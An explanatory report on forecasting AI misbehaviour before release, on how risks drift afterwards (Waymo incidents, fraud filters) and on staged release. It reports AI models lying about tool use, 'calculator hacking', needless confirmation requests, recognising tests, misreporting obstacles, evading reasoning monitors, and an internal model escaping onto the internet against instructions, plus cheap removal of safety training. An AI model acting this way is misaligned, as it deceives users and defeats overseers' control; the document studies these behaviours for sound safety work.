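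The sample covered only conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the models, from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's own staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, and the coding tool Codex. The main results therefore provide little evidence about business use or about agents that work for hours on a user's files.

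For the three older models, the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. They therefore could not have fitted the GPT-5.4 forecasts to the outcomes, but the version they evaluate in the paper was not available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

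### How accurate the forecasts were

A company deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. To predict this, Williams and colleagues compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. They looked at misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories that Challenging Prompts also cover, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 categories, it was right for 84% of changes this large.

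Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were the ties on extremism, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. When small changes are included as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation did better in each comparison, but the 92% comes from a small number of cases.

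The researchers also compared the forecast rates with the real ones for 60 combinations of category and model. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of just under 0.9 both for the simulation and for a forecast based on the assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2.

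For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories than assuming no change did, but it was no better on average on the measure the researchers had chosen beforehand. Its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer does not know in advance which categories will change.

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
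|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's best forecast was for lying about tools, one of the most common forms of misbehaviour. The rate of such lies more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. But it also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, and that rate rose.

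The simulation's largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This occurred 21 times as often as predicted. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the four deployments. When they went back and ran the search for new misbehaviour on a simulation of GPT-5.1, they found it. OpenAI could therefore have used the method to find the problem before release, even though the method's later estimate of the rate was far too low. This is limited evidence that the search would find other kinds of misbehaviour, because it is a single success with a fairly common one.

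After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers also searched about 700,000 of its real conversations and found nothing new. They designed this check to catch any behaviour that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assumed their search would detect anything that appeared at least ten times.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a method that makes its releases look predictable. Its staff chose the categories, an OpenAI model judged the replies, and nobody outside the company can check the private logs. But the researchers published their forecasts before looking at the outcomes and reported that one of their main hypotheses had failed. They also corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method, which weakened the case that the simulation estimates rates better than Challenging Prompts do. The chance of seeing an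 advantage this large by luck rose from 0.6% to 4.7%, and with the original March forecasts it had been 13%. The researchers caution against treating this result as confirmation.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people's conversations have changed since the developer collected the sample, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by replaying its own conversations. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of a misbehaviour when model $X$ answers conversations from $Y$'s deployment, and $r(X)$ the rate in $X$'s real use. Then

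$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the forecast divided by the true value. The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed conversations, because the model and the simulated conditions stay the same. The second measures the effect of unrealistic conditions, because the conversations come from the same deployment. If one ratio were 2 and the other 0.5, the errors would cancel and the forecast would be exactly right by accident. The researchers found that the errors did sometimes partly cancel.

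Unrealistic conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfectly realistic conditions, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used in the real product, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, the next forecasts should be noticeably better, but they have not yet shown that.

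The conversations also change from week to week. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt during that time. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get variety, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

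### Whether a model recognises a replay

Replayed conversations looked much more like real use to GPT-5.2 than conventional tests did. The researchers measured how often it classified a transcript as a test, how often it mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning, and how often it reasoned about how somebody would check its work, which they call *metagaming*. All three rates in the replay were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. In alignment tests, metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

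In this experiment, though, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, and might notice that the earlier replies are not its own. Li and colleagues found that conversations keep traces of the model that produced them. All the models they tested rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models. The difference persisted after the researchers had another model rewrite up to the last nine messages. Two successive GPT models probably resemble each other more than Claude and Gemini do, so the problem may be small for OpenAI's forecasts. It would matter more to an outside auditor who replayed one company's conversations with another company's model.

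### Simulating tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text, but an agent working on somebody's code may make hundreds of tool calls, and the result of each can depend on files and websites that have since changed. The developer can't safely give the new model access to live systems, because it might leak information or delete files during the test.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to make up the result of each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, and gave the simulating model several aids:

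- the record of the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any errors that occurred at the time;
- a copy of the code as it stood at that moment, in an isolated environment where harmless commands could really run;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions;
- access to network services that allowed reading but not writing.

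The realism test gave a model based on GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one, and the model had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This result is promising, but GPT-5.4 also did the simulating, and a person or a stronger model might notice things it missed. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use. They also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but did not report how those compared with its behaviour after release. The aids help less when a new model takes a very different approach from the old one, since the original record then gives little evidence of what would have happened.

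### What outsiders can do with public conversations

An independent auditor usually has no access to a company's logs. To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more often 64% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Auditors outside a company usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the judging model, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

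An outsider could use public conversations, such as those in WildChat, to get a rough idea of which problems are common and to compare companies that would not share their logs. But WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others. They also can't be used to predict how agents that use tools will behave.

### Invented customers at a bank

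A replay stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more than one, but a customer-service agent may need several exchanges to find out what a customer wants. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses language models to play the customers. The simulated customers respond to whatever the agent says, and the simulator makes up the results of the agent's tool calls, so a test never touches a real account. Most of the researchers work for Nubank, and the others work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

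One study compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that answers questions about card delivery. The simulator identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74. With only four versions, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator, a language model told only to act like a customer, ranked the best version last.

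The invented customers also wrote much more than real ones, typically 111 words over six messages compared with 19 words over three. Nearly a quarter of real customers sent only one message. An agent that does well with patient, thorough customers may do worse with someone who types four words and leaves. Bank staff who read a mixture of real and simulated conversations correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones.

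Nubank uses the simulator to decide what to try on real customers, which requires less accuracy than forecasting a rate. It tested 29 configurations of its newer card-management agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose one built on an open-weight model. In simulation, this configuration failed to look up necessary information 35% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the existing agent. The team revised the prompt to reduce these failures. In a live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 8.8 percentage points higher than with the existing model, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

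These live results show that the simulator can help a company find a good candidate, but not how many good candidates it wrongly rejected, because those never reached customers. Since the simulator makes up the bank's side of every transaction, it cannot reveal when the real card system is slow or has recorded the wrong address.

### What a replay of the past leaves out

Old conversations reflect what people thought the old model could do. If a model handles spreadsheets badly, people soon stop giving it spreadsheets, so the logs will contain few such requests when a better model arrives. Williams and colleagues warn that their results for successive GPT-5 models are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. New tools, connections to other services and events in the news create the same problem.

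People also react to the new model. A user who gets a warmer reply may confide more in the next message, but the replay ends before that message. Comparing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's gives some idea of how much such reactions matter, because the later conversations include them. The change in conversations altered the forecasts by a factor of about 2.5 at most. But the later conversations came from the second and third weeks after release, when few people would have had time to develop new habits, and the two models were fairly similar.

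Attackers are the least likely to repeat what they did before. The logs contain the tricks that people tried on the old model, including some that the new model refuses. After release, attackers will look for whatever works on the new model. Serious attacks may also be too rare to appear in a random sample, even one of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend deliberate stress tests alongside the simulation.

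## How risks change after release

Even a test that covered every context in which people use the system on the day of release, in the right proportions and with no counting errors, would go out of date. The frequency of each context, the chance of failure in it and the severity of the harm can all change after release. Users find new uses for the system and come to rely on it, attackers adapt, developers and customers alter it, and the world around it changes. Many copies can also fail at the same time, which testing one copy can't reveal.

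Several of the best-documented cases come from Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Alphabet, because it has to answer to regulators in public.

### New uses and growing reliance

California does not let driverless taxis carry children without an adult, but some parents have let teenagers ride alone in Waymos. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) asked for an end to the ban and argued that the risks are much like those of other transport that minors already use. However, the consequences of a failure can depend on who the passenger is. If a car gets stuck, Waymo tells riders to stay seated and belted, but lets them get out if they think it best. A twelve-year-old stuck in the middle of a junction is less able than an adult to make that decision.

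General-purpose AI has many more possible new uses. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in a thousand of them tries something that nobody tested, that is at least 700,000 people.

As people come to rely on AI, its failures do more harm, even if they become no more common. Some programmers turned down METR's second experiment because they did not want to work without AI. An outage that would have been a nuisance to them a year earlier could now stop their work.

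### Attackers adapt

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

Attackers can increase the risk from a system without changing it, by making the requests it fails on more common. Suppose an odd request always gets past a chatbot's safeguards, but only one user in ten million would type it by chance. Once somebody posts it on a forum, thousands of people may copy it in a week. If the developer blocks it, the attackers look for another. Some attackers are probably well funded, since Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

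### When a system changes its own data

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a mathematical form. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be its loss, or the cost of its error, on a case $z$. A test before release measures the average loss on cases from some existing distribution $D_0$:

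$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_0}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

If people react to the model, the cases it meets in use come from a distribution $D(\theta)$ that depends on the model itself. Its average loss in use is its *performative risk*:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, so changing the model changes both its errors and the cases it receives. A fraud filter affects the cases it receives, but a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, so the forecast's $D(\theta)$ is just $D_0$.

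A hypothetical bank handles equal numbers of overseas purchases and gift-card purchases. Its staff can check half of all payments, and a check always catches fraud. Because 90% of the fraud is in overseas purchases, the bank trains a filter that sends all of those for checking and none of the gift-card purchases. On past data, the filter catches 90% of fraud. But fraudsters notice, and within a month they have moved 90% of their fraud to gift-card purchases, so the filter catches only 10%. When the bank retrains the filter on the new data, it sends gift-card purchases for checking instead, and the fraudsters move back to overseas purchases.

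| Filter | Fraud caught on the data available at its release | Fraud caught after fraudsters react |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all overseas purchases | 90% | 10% |
| Retrained: checks all gift cards | 90% | 10% |
| Checks a random half of each | 50% | 50% |

The random filter looks much worse than the others before release but performs five times better than they do once in use. The first test was still accurate, because the filter did catch 90% of fraud on the day of release.

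The random filter is also *performatively stable*, which means that it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

If fraudsters respond by splitting their efforts evenly, the bank has no reason to change its model when it retrains, so the model is stable. A stable model doesn't always have the lowest performative risk, meaning the expected loss on the data that results from deploying it, but this one does.

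Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data change little enough in response to changes in the model. Suppose that changing the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. Retraining then converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change with the parameters or the data. The fraudsters break this condition because, near an even split, a tiny change in the checks moves most of the fraud.

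Real fraudsters are slower and less well informed than these, and some know only one method. In practice, a bank can't determine $D(\theta)$ from its old records. It has to guess how people will react, or try the filter and observe what they do. People who aren't opponents can react too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* cites work on feedback between people and AI that amplifies biases.

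### Updates, and the school buses in Austin

Developers and customers often change AI systems after release. For example, a chatbot released without the ability to send email can do so once a company connects it to a mail account, and it can then fail in new ways.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator of vehicle safety. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes decided that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved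 the car on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. It identified the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Stopping for a school bus is an obvious behavior to retest after every update, because drivers are legally required to do it. Whether such a test would have caught the fault depends on how many encounters it included. In *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the cars met thousands of school buses a week. If that meant 3,000, there was roughly one citation for every 1,800 encounters in the seven weeks when the citations occurred.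 The true failure rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. But at one in 1,800, a few hundred random encounters would probably not have revealed the fault, and Waymo would have needed tests aimed at the circumstances in which a car might seem to be in a bus's way.

According to Waymo, the behaviour "only manifested" with the August release, but the release may not account for every violation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release. This count is weak evidence of an older fault because it does not date each incident. However, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation, also treated earlier incidents as likely.

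The violations continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo with nobody inside stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This time the immediate error was the worker's, so the recalled software can't be the whole explanation. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause.

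In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

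Waymo also maintains that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That could be true, as five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, and the violation counts don't include how many stopped buses each group encountered.

### The world drifts

A system can also go out of date even if its developer doesn't change it. The effect is much like moving a model to another hospital, though no one has chosen to change where it is used. If doctors revise the recommended dose of a drug, a chatbot trained before the change may keep giving the old dose, which was correct when the developer tested it.

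Roads change faster than medical guidelines. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo systems because the software might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving. Waymo paused its freeway rides across the country while it improved the software, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the state ordered the cars off its freeways in November, after they had further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Another recall followed an incident in April in which an empty Waymo encountered an impassable flooded road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

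Developers of self-driving cars can't predict which lane will close next March, but they know that roadworks and floods close lanes, so they can test how the cars respond when the road no longer matches their map.

### Many copies fail together

If each of $n$ cars fails with probability $p$ in a given hour, the expected number of failures is $np$, whether or not the failures are linked. The spread around that average is another matter. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two cars, the variance of the total is

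$$np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

If each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of failing in a given hour, an average of 8 will fail. If the cars fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, and a city will almost never see 30 failures in the same hour. If the correlation between any two cars' failures is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 25. Copies of one model are likely to have correlated failures, because they run the same software and may all meet the same unusual event.

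On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars remained stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

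In its filing to the Commission, Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its entire fleet. A blackout could overwhelm them, as a hypothetical example shows. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes a minute, the workers receive 3,000 requests an hour and can handle 4,200. If a blackout makes 800 of those cars ask every five minutes instead, requests rise to 11,800 an hour, nearly three times what the workers can handle. A test of one car at one dark signal would miss this problem,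 because a single request would get a prompt reply.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to spend time moving another stalled Waymo when they arrived at the burning substation that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

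Power cuts are ordinary events, and Waymo had already programmed a rule for dark signals, though it called the circumstances a "novel challenge". There had also been warnings about the rest of the system. The agency describes an emergency in June 2025 when dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalls writing earlier that year that he did not know what the cars do while they wait for remote help. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

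*Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* quotes a company statement that Waymo introduced the requests for human confirmation out of caution "during our early deployment" and was now refining them to "match our current scale". The requests were a sensible safeguard with a few dozen cars, but with hundreds in one blackout they helped to block the streets. Waymo could have foreseen this by estimating how many cars would send requests at once.

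Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Neither change would do much about crowds. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic and unexpected road closures after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some stayed there until their batteries ran out. The transport agency wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to rehearse those plans with the city. Koopman goes further, arguing in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

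### New risks and missed ones

After a failure, it is worth asking whether the risk was there on the day of release. Let $r(v, t)$ be the risk from version $v$ of a system under the conditions at time $t$. If the developer released version 0 at time 0, and version 1 is now running at time 1, then

$$r(1,1) = r(0,0) + [\,r(1,0) - r(0,0)\,] + [\,r(1,1) - r(1,0)\,]$$

The term $r(0,0)$ is the risk at release. Any part of it that the tests did not reveal is a missed risk. The difference $r(1,0) - r(0,0)$ comes from changes to the system, and $r(1,1) - r(1,0)$ comes from changes in its circumstances.

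Developers can address a missed risk by testing better before release and trying to learn why the earlier tests left it out. Tay is an example of a missed risk, since the trick users played on it worked on its first day. When an update creates a risk, the developer has to repeat old tests on each new version, including tests of behaviour that the update was not meant to affect. Better testing of the original version would not have prevented this risk. When a risk comes from changed circumstances, the original approval needs limits on what it covers. For example, a regulator could approve a fleet of 500 cars in one city and require a new review before the company runs 1,000.

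The blackout fits that last description best, because the cars already waited for answers before it, but the number waiting had grown. The school-bus violations are harder to classify. Waymo could replay recorded encounters using the software from before and after 20 August. If the older version also drove past buses, part of the risk had been missed earlier, and reversing the August change would not remove it. The remote worker's mistake in January may also reflect an older weakness, since any system that depends on a person's answer will sometimes get a wrong one.

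Some new risks are foreseeable. The fraud filter's failure arose only after release, but anyone who had thought about fraudsters' incentives could have predicted it. But the bank would have to try a different filter on some real payments to find out how fraudsters would respond to it.

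## How staged release works

In a *staged release*, a developer opens a system to more people in steps and decides at each step whether to continue, stop or go back. This limits how many people a fault can affect while the developer is still learning how often it occurs. For example, a bank that has to try a new fraud filter on real payments can start with a small share of them.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

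OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November.

OpenAI used the time to work with outside researchers and published what they learned. Readers found the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest model's. Extremist groups could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, and the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

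The lack of misuse is weak evidence, because until November nobody could misuse the largest model without first building a copy. Two graduate students built and published a model of the same size in August, so OpenAI's schedule controlled access only to its own version. OpenAI also could not reverse any step, because it published the model's parameters. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can instead give the same model to a few users first and then to more.

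Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, later described release as a gradient. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises it as running from fully closed to fully open models, with staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access and downloadable parameters in between. Each step towards openness gives up some control. In the middle of this range is what Toby Shevlane calls *structured access*, where the developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls, so it can enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut people off.

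### The seven stages

A full sequence has seven stages, though few systems go through all of them.

| Stage | Who could come to harm | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Research in isolation | Nobody outside, if the isolation holds | Almost everything |
| Internal use | Staff, and anyone the model can reach online | Access and most changes to files, but not a leak |
| Shadow mode | Nobody through the outputs, though the system handles real people's data | Nothing needs undoing except the stored data |
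| Selected outside users | The chosen organisations and their customers | Access |
| Canary release | A small share of ordinary users | The new version, by returning those users to the old one |
| General access | All users and the people their use affects | The new version, at a growing cost to those who rely on it |
| Open weights | The same people, plus the targets of anyone who removes the safeguards | Nothing, for copies that people have already downloaded |

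A model in an isolated research environment has no ordinary users, so this stage reveals little about the contexts in which people will use it. The stage is well suited to finding dangerous abilities, because testers can switch off the safeguards, use a lot of computing power and repeat an attempt thousands of times. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, and the company's leadership can reject the recommendation.

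*Internal use* gives the model real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. In limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. In one case, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, even though OpenAI had told it to keep them private.

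Staff are unusual users, however. They know a lot about how models fail, and very few of them resemble, for example, a seventeen-year-old recovering from anorexia who asks a chatbot for dieting advice. Their work also tends to involve long chains of actions, where an acceptable final answer can hide a bad step. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends judging agents by what they did during a task as well as by the result. For example, a company could require an agent to stay within its permissions throughout and leave a complete record.

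In *shadow mode*, the system receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. Mass General Brigham tested a sepsis model this way. The test measured the model's accuracy on each type of ward but could not show whether nurses would respond to the alerts, because they never saw any.

Shadow mode suits systems that score or predict. For chatbots and agents it has much the same limits as replaying old conversations, because users respond only to the old system and the new one's actions never take effect.

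Selected outside users bring their own software, data and customers. Twenty organisations can easily produce a million uses, but those uses are less varied than the total suggests, because each organisation tends to use a system in much the same way every day. If a fault depends on how an organisation has set up the system, there have been only 20 tests. Even if none of the 20 met the fault, the 95% upper bound on the share of organisations that would meet it is 14%, or about one in seven. That calculation assumes the 20 were chosen at random, but developers usually pick capable organisations that they trust.

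*General access* follows a *canary release*, which gives the new version to a small random share of users. General access adds contexts that nobody selected, including attacks. It also lets a developer check how well its tests matched real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models which often reason about how their work will be checked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it detects a test. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

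Before general access, companies often publish a *system card*, a report of test results and safeguards. A card informs people about a decision without setting a pass mark. The commentator thezvi quotes the card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the card, these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, then released the models in November 2026.

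With *open weights*, outside researchers can study a model much more closely than they could through a company's interface. The developer may learn less, because it no longer sees how people use the copies. Toh and Jain also point out that tests of the published model are weak evidence about altered versions. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. So before an open release, a developer would have to show that the model is acceptably safe even without its safeguards, or that the safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away.

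### A canary release in numbers

Suppose people use a chatbot a million times a day, and the developer sends a random 1% of those uses to a new version. The new version has a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, and monitoring catches half of the failures. With 10,000 uses a day, the new version fails about once a day, and the developer notices a failure about every two days. The chance of having noticed at least one after $t$ days is

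$$1 - e^{-0.5t}$$

This reaches 95% after six days, by which time about 6 failures have occurred. If everybody had been using the new version, there would have been about 600.

That comparison is a little unfair to the full release, because the developer would also have noticed the fault sooner. With 50 noticed failures a day, detection would be 95% likely within an hour and a half, again after about 6 failures. To see where the benefit of a canary comes from, let $N$ be the number of uses a day, $f$ the share that goes to the new version, $p$ the failure rate and $q$ the share of failures that monitoring catches. The time until detection is 95% likely is

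$$T = \frac{3}{fNpq}$$

The number of failures in that time is $fNp \times T$, or $3/q$, which does not depend on $f$. A smaller canary takes longer to reveal the fault, but just as many people suffer from it before anyone notices.

A canary reduces the number of failures that occur afterwards. If staff need another $d$ days to confirm the problem, find the cause and withdraw the version, a further $fNpd$ failures occur. With a delay of two days, that is 2 failures in the canary and 200 in a full release. A canary is therefore most useful when a harm takes time to appear or people take time to respond. Waymo, for example, finished installing its fix eight weeks after the first known school-bus violation.

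One alert may not be enough to act on, because the old version probably fails sometimes too. Suppose the old version has the same fault once in 20,000 uses, half as often as the new one. In a group of this size, the developer would then expect to notice about one failure every four days at the old rate and one every two days at the new rate. It would take roughly two months to tell the two rates apart with 95% confidence and only a 5% chance of missing the change. To find out sooner, the developer would need a larger canary or better monitoring.

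Much rarer faults would almost certainly go unnoticed. A failure that occurs once in 100 million uses would appear in this canary about once in 27 years, and the chance of noticing it within the six days would be about 0.03%. After everyone had the new version, the failure would occur about every 100 days.

The choice of users matters as well as their number. If the 1% are volunteers, they may be keener and more skilled than other users, so what the developer learns from them may not apply to everyone else.

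Some failures also depend on $f$ itself. Trying new software in 1% of a taxi fleet, for example, would not reveal that a blackout could overwhelm the remote workers. Fraudsters have little reason to change their methods for a filter that checks 1% of payments. Developers can widen a canary in several steps, say to 10% and then 50%, and check at each step for queues, shared faults and changes in people's behaviour. Each step has to last long enough for such problems to appear.

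### What the releases of 2026 could teach

In 2026 several leading companies gave their most capable models to selected organisations before, or instead of, releasing them to the public. The main reason was computer security. Anthropic had warned that malicious hackers could exploit its Mythos model's skill at finding software flaws (Associated Press, 2026). That spring the company offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, largely so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Giving defenders a head start can justify a restricted release even if the developer learns nothing from it.

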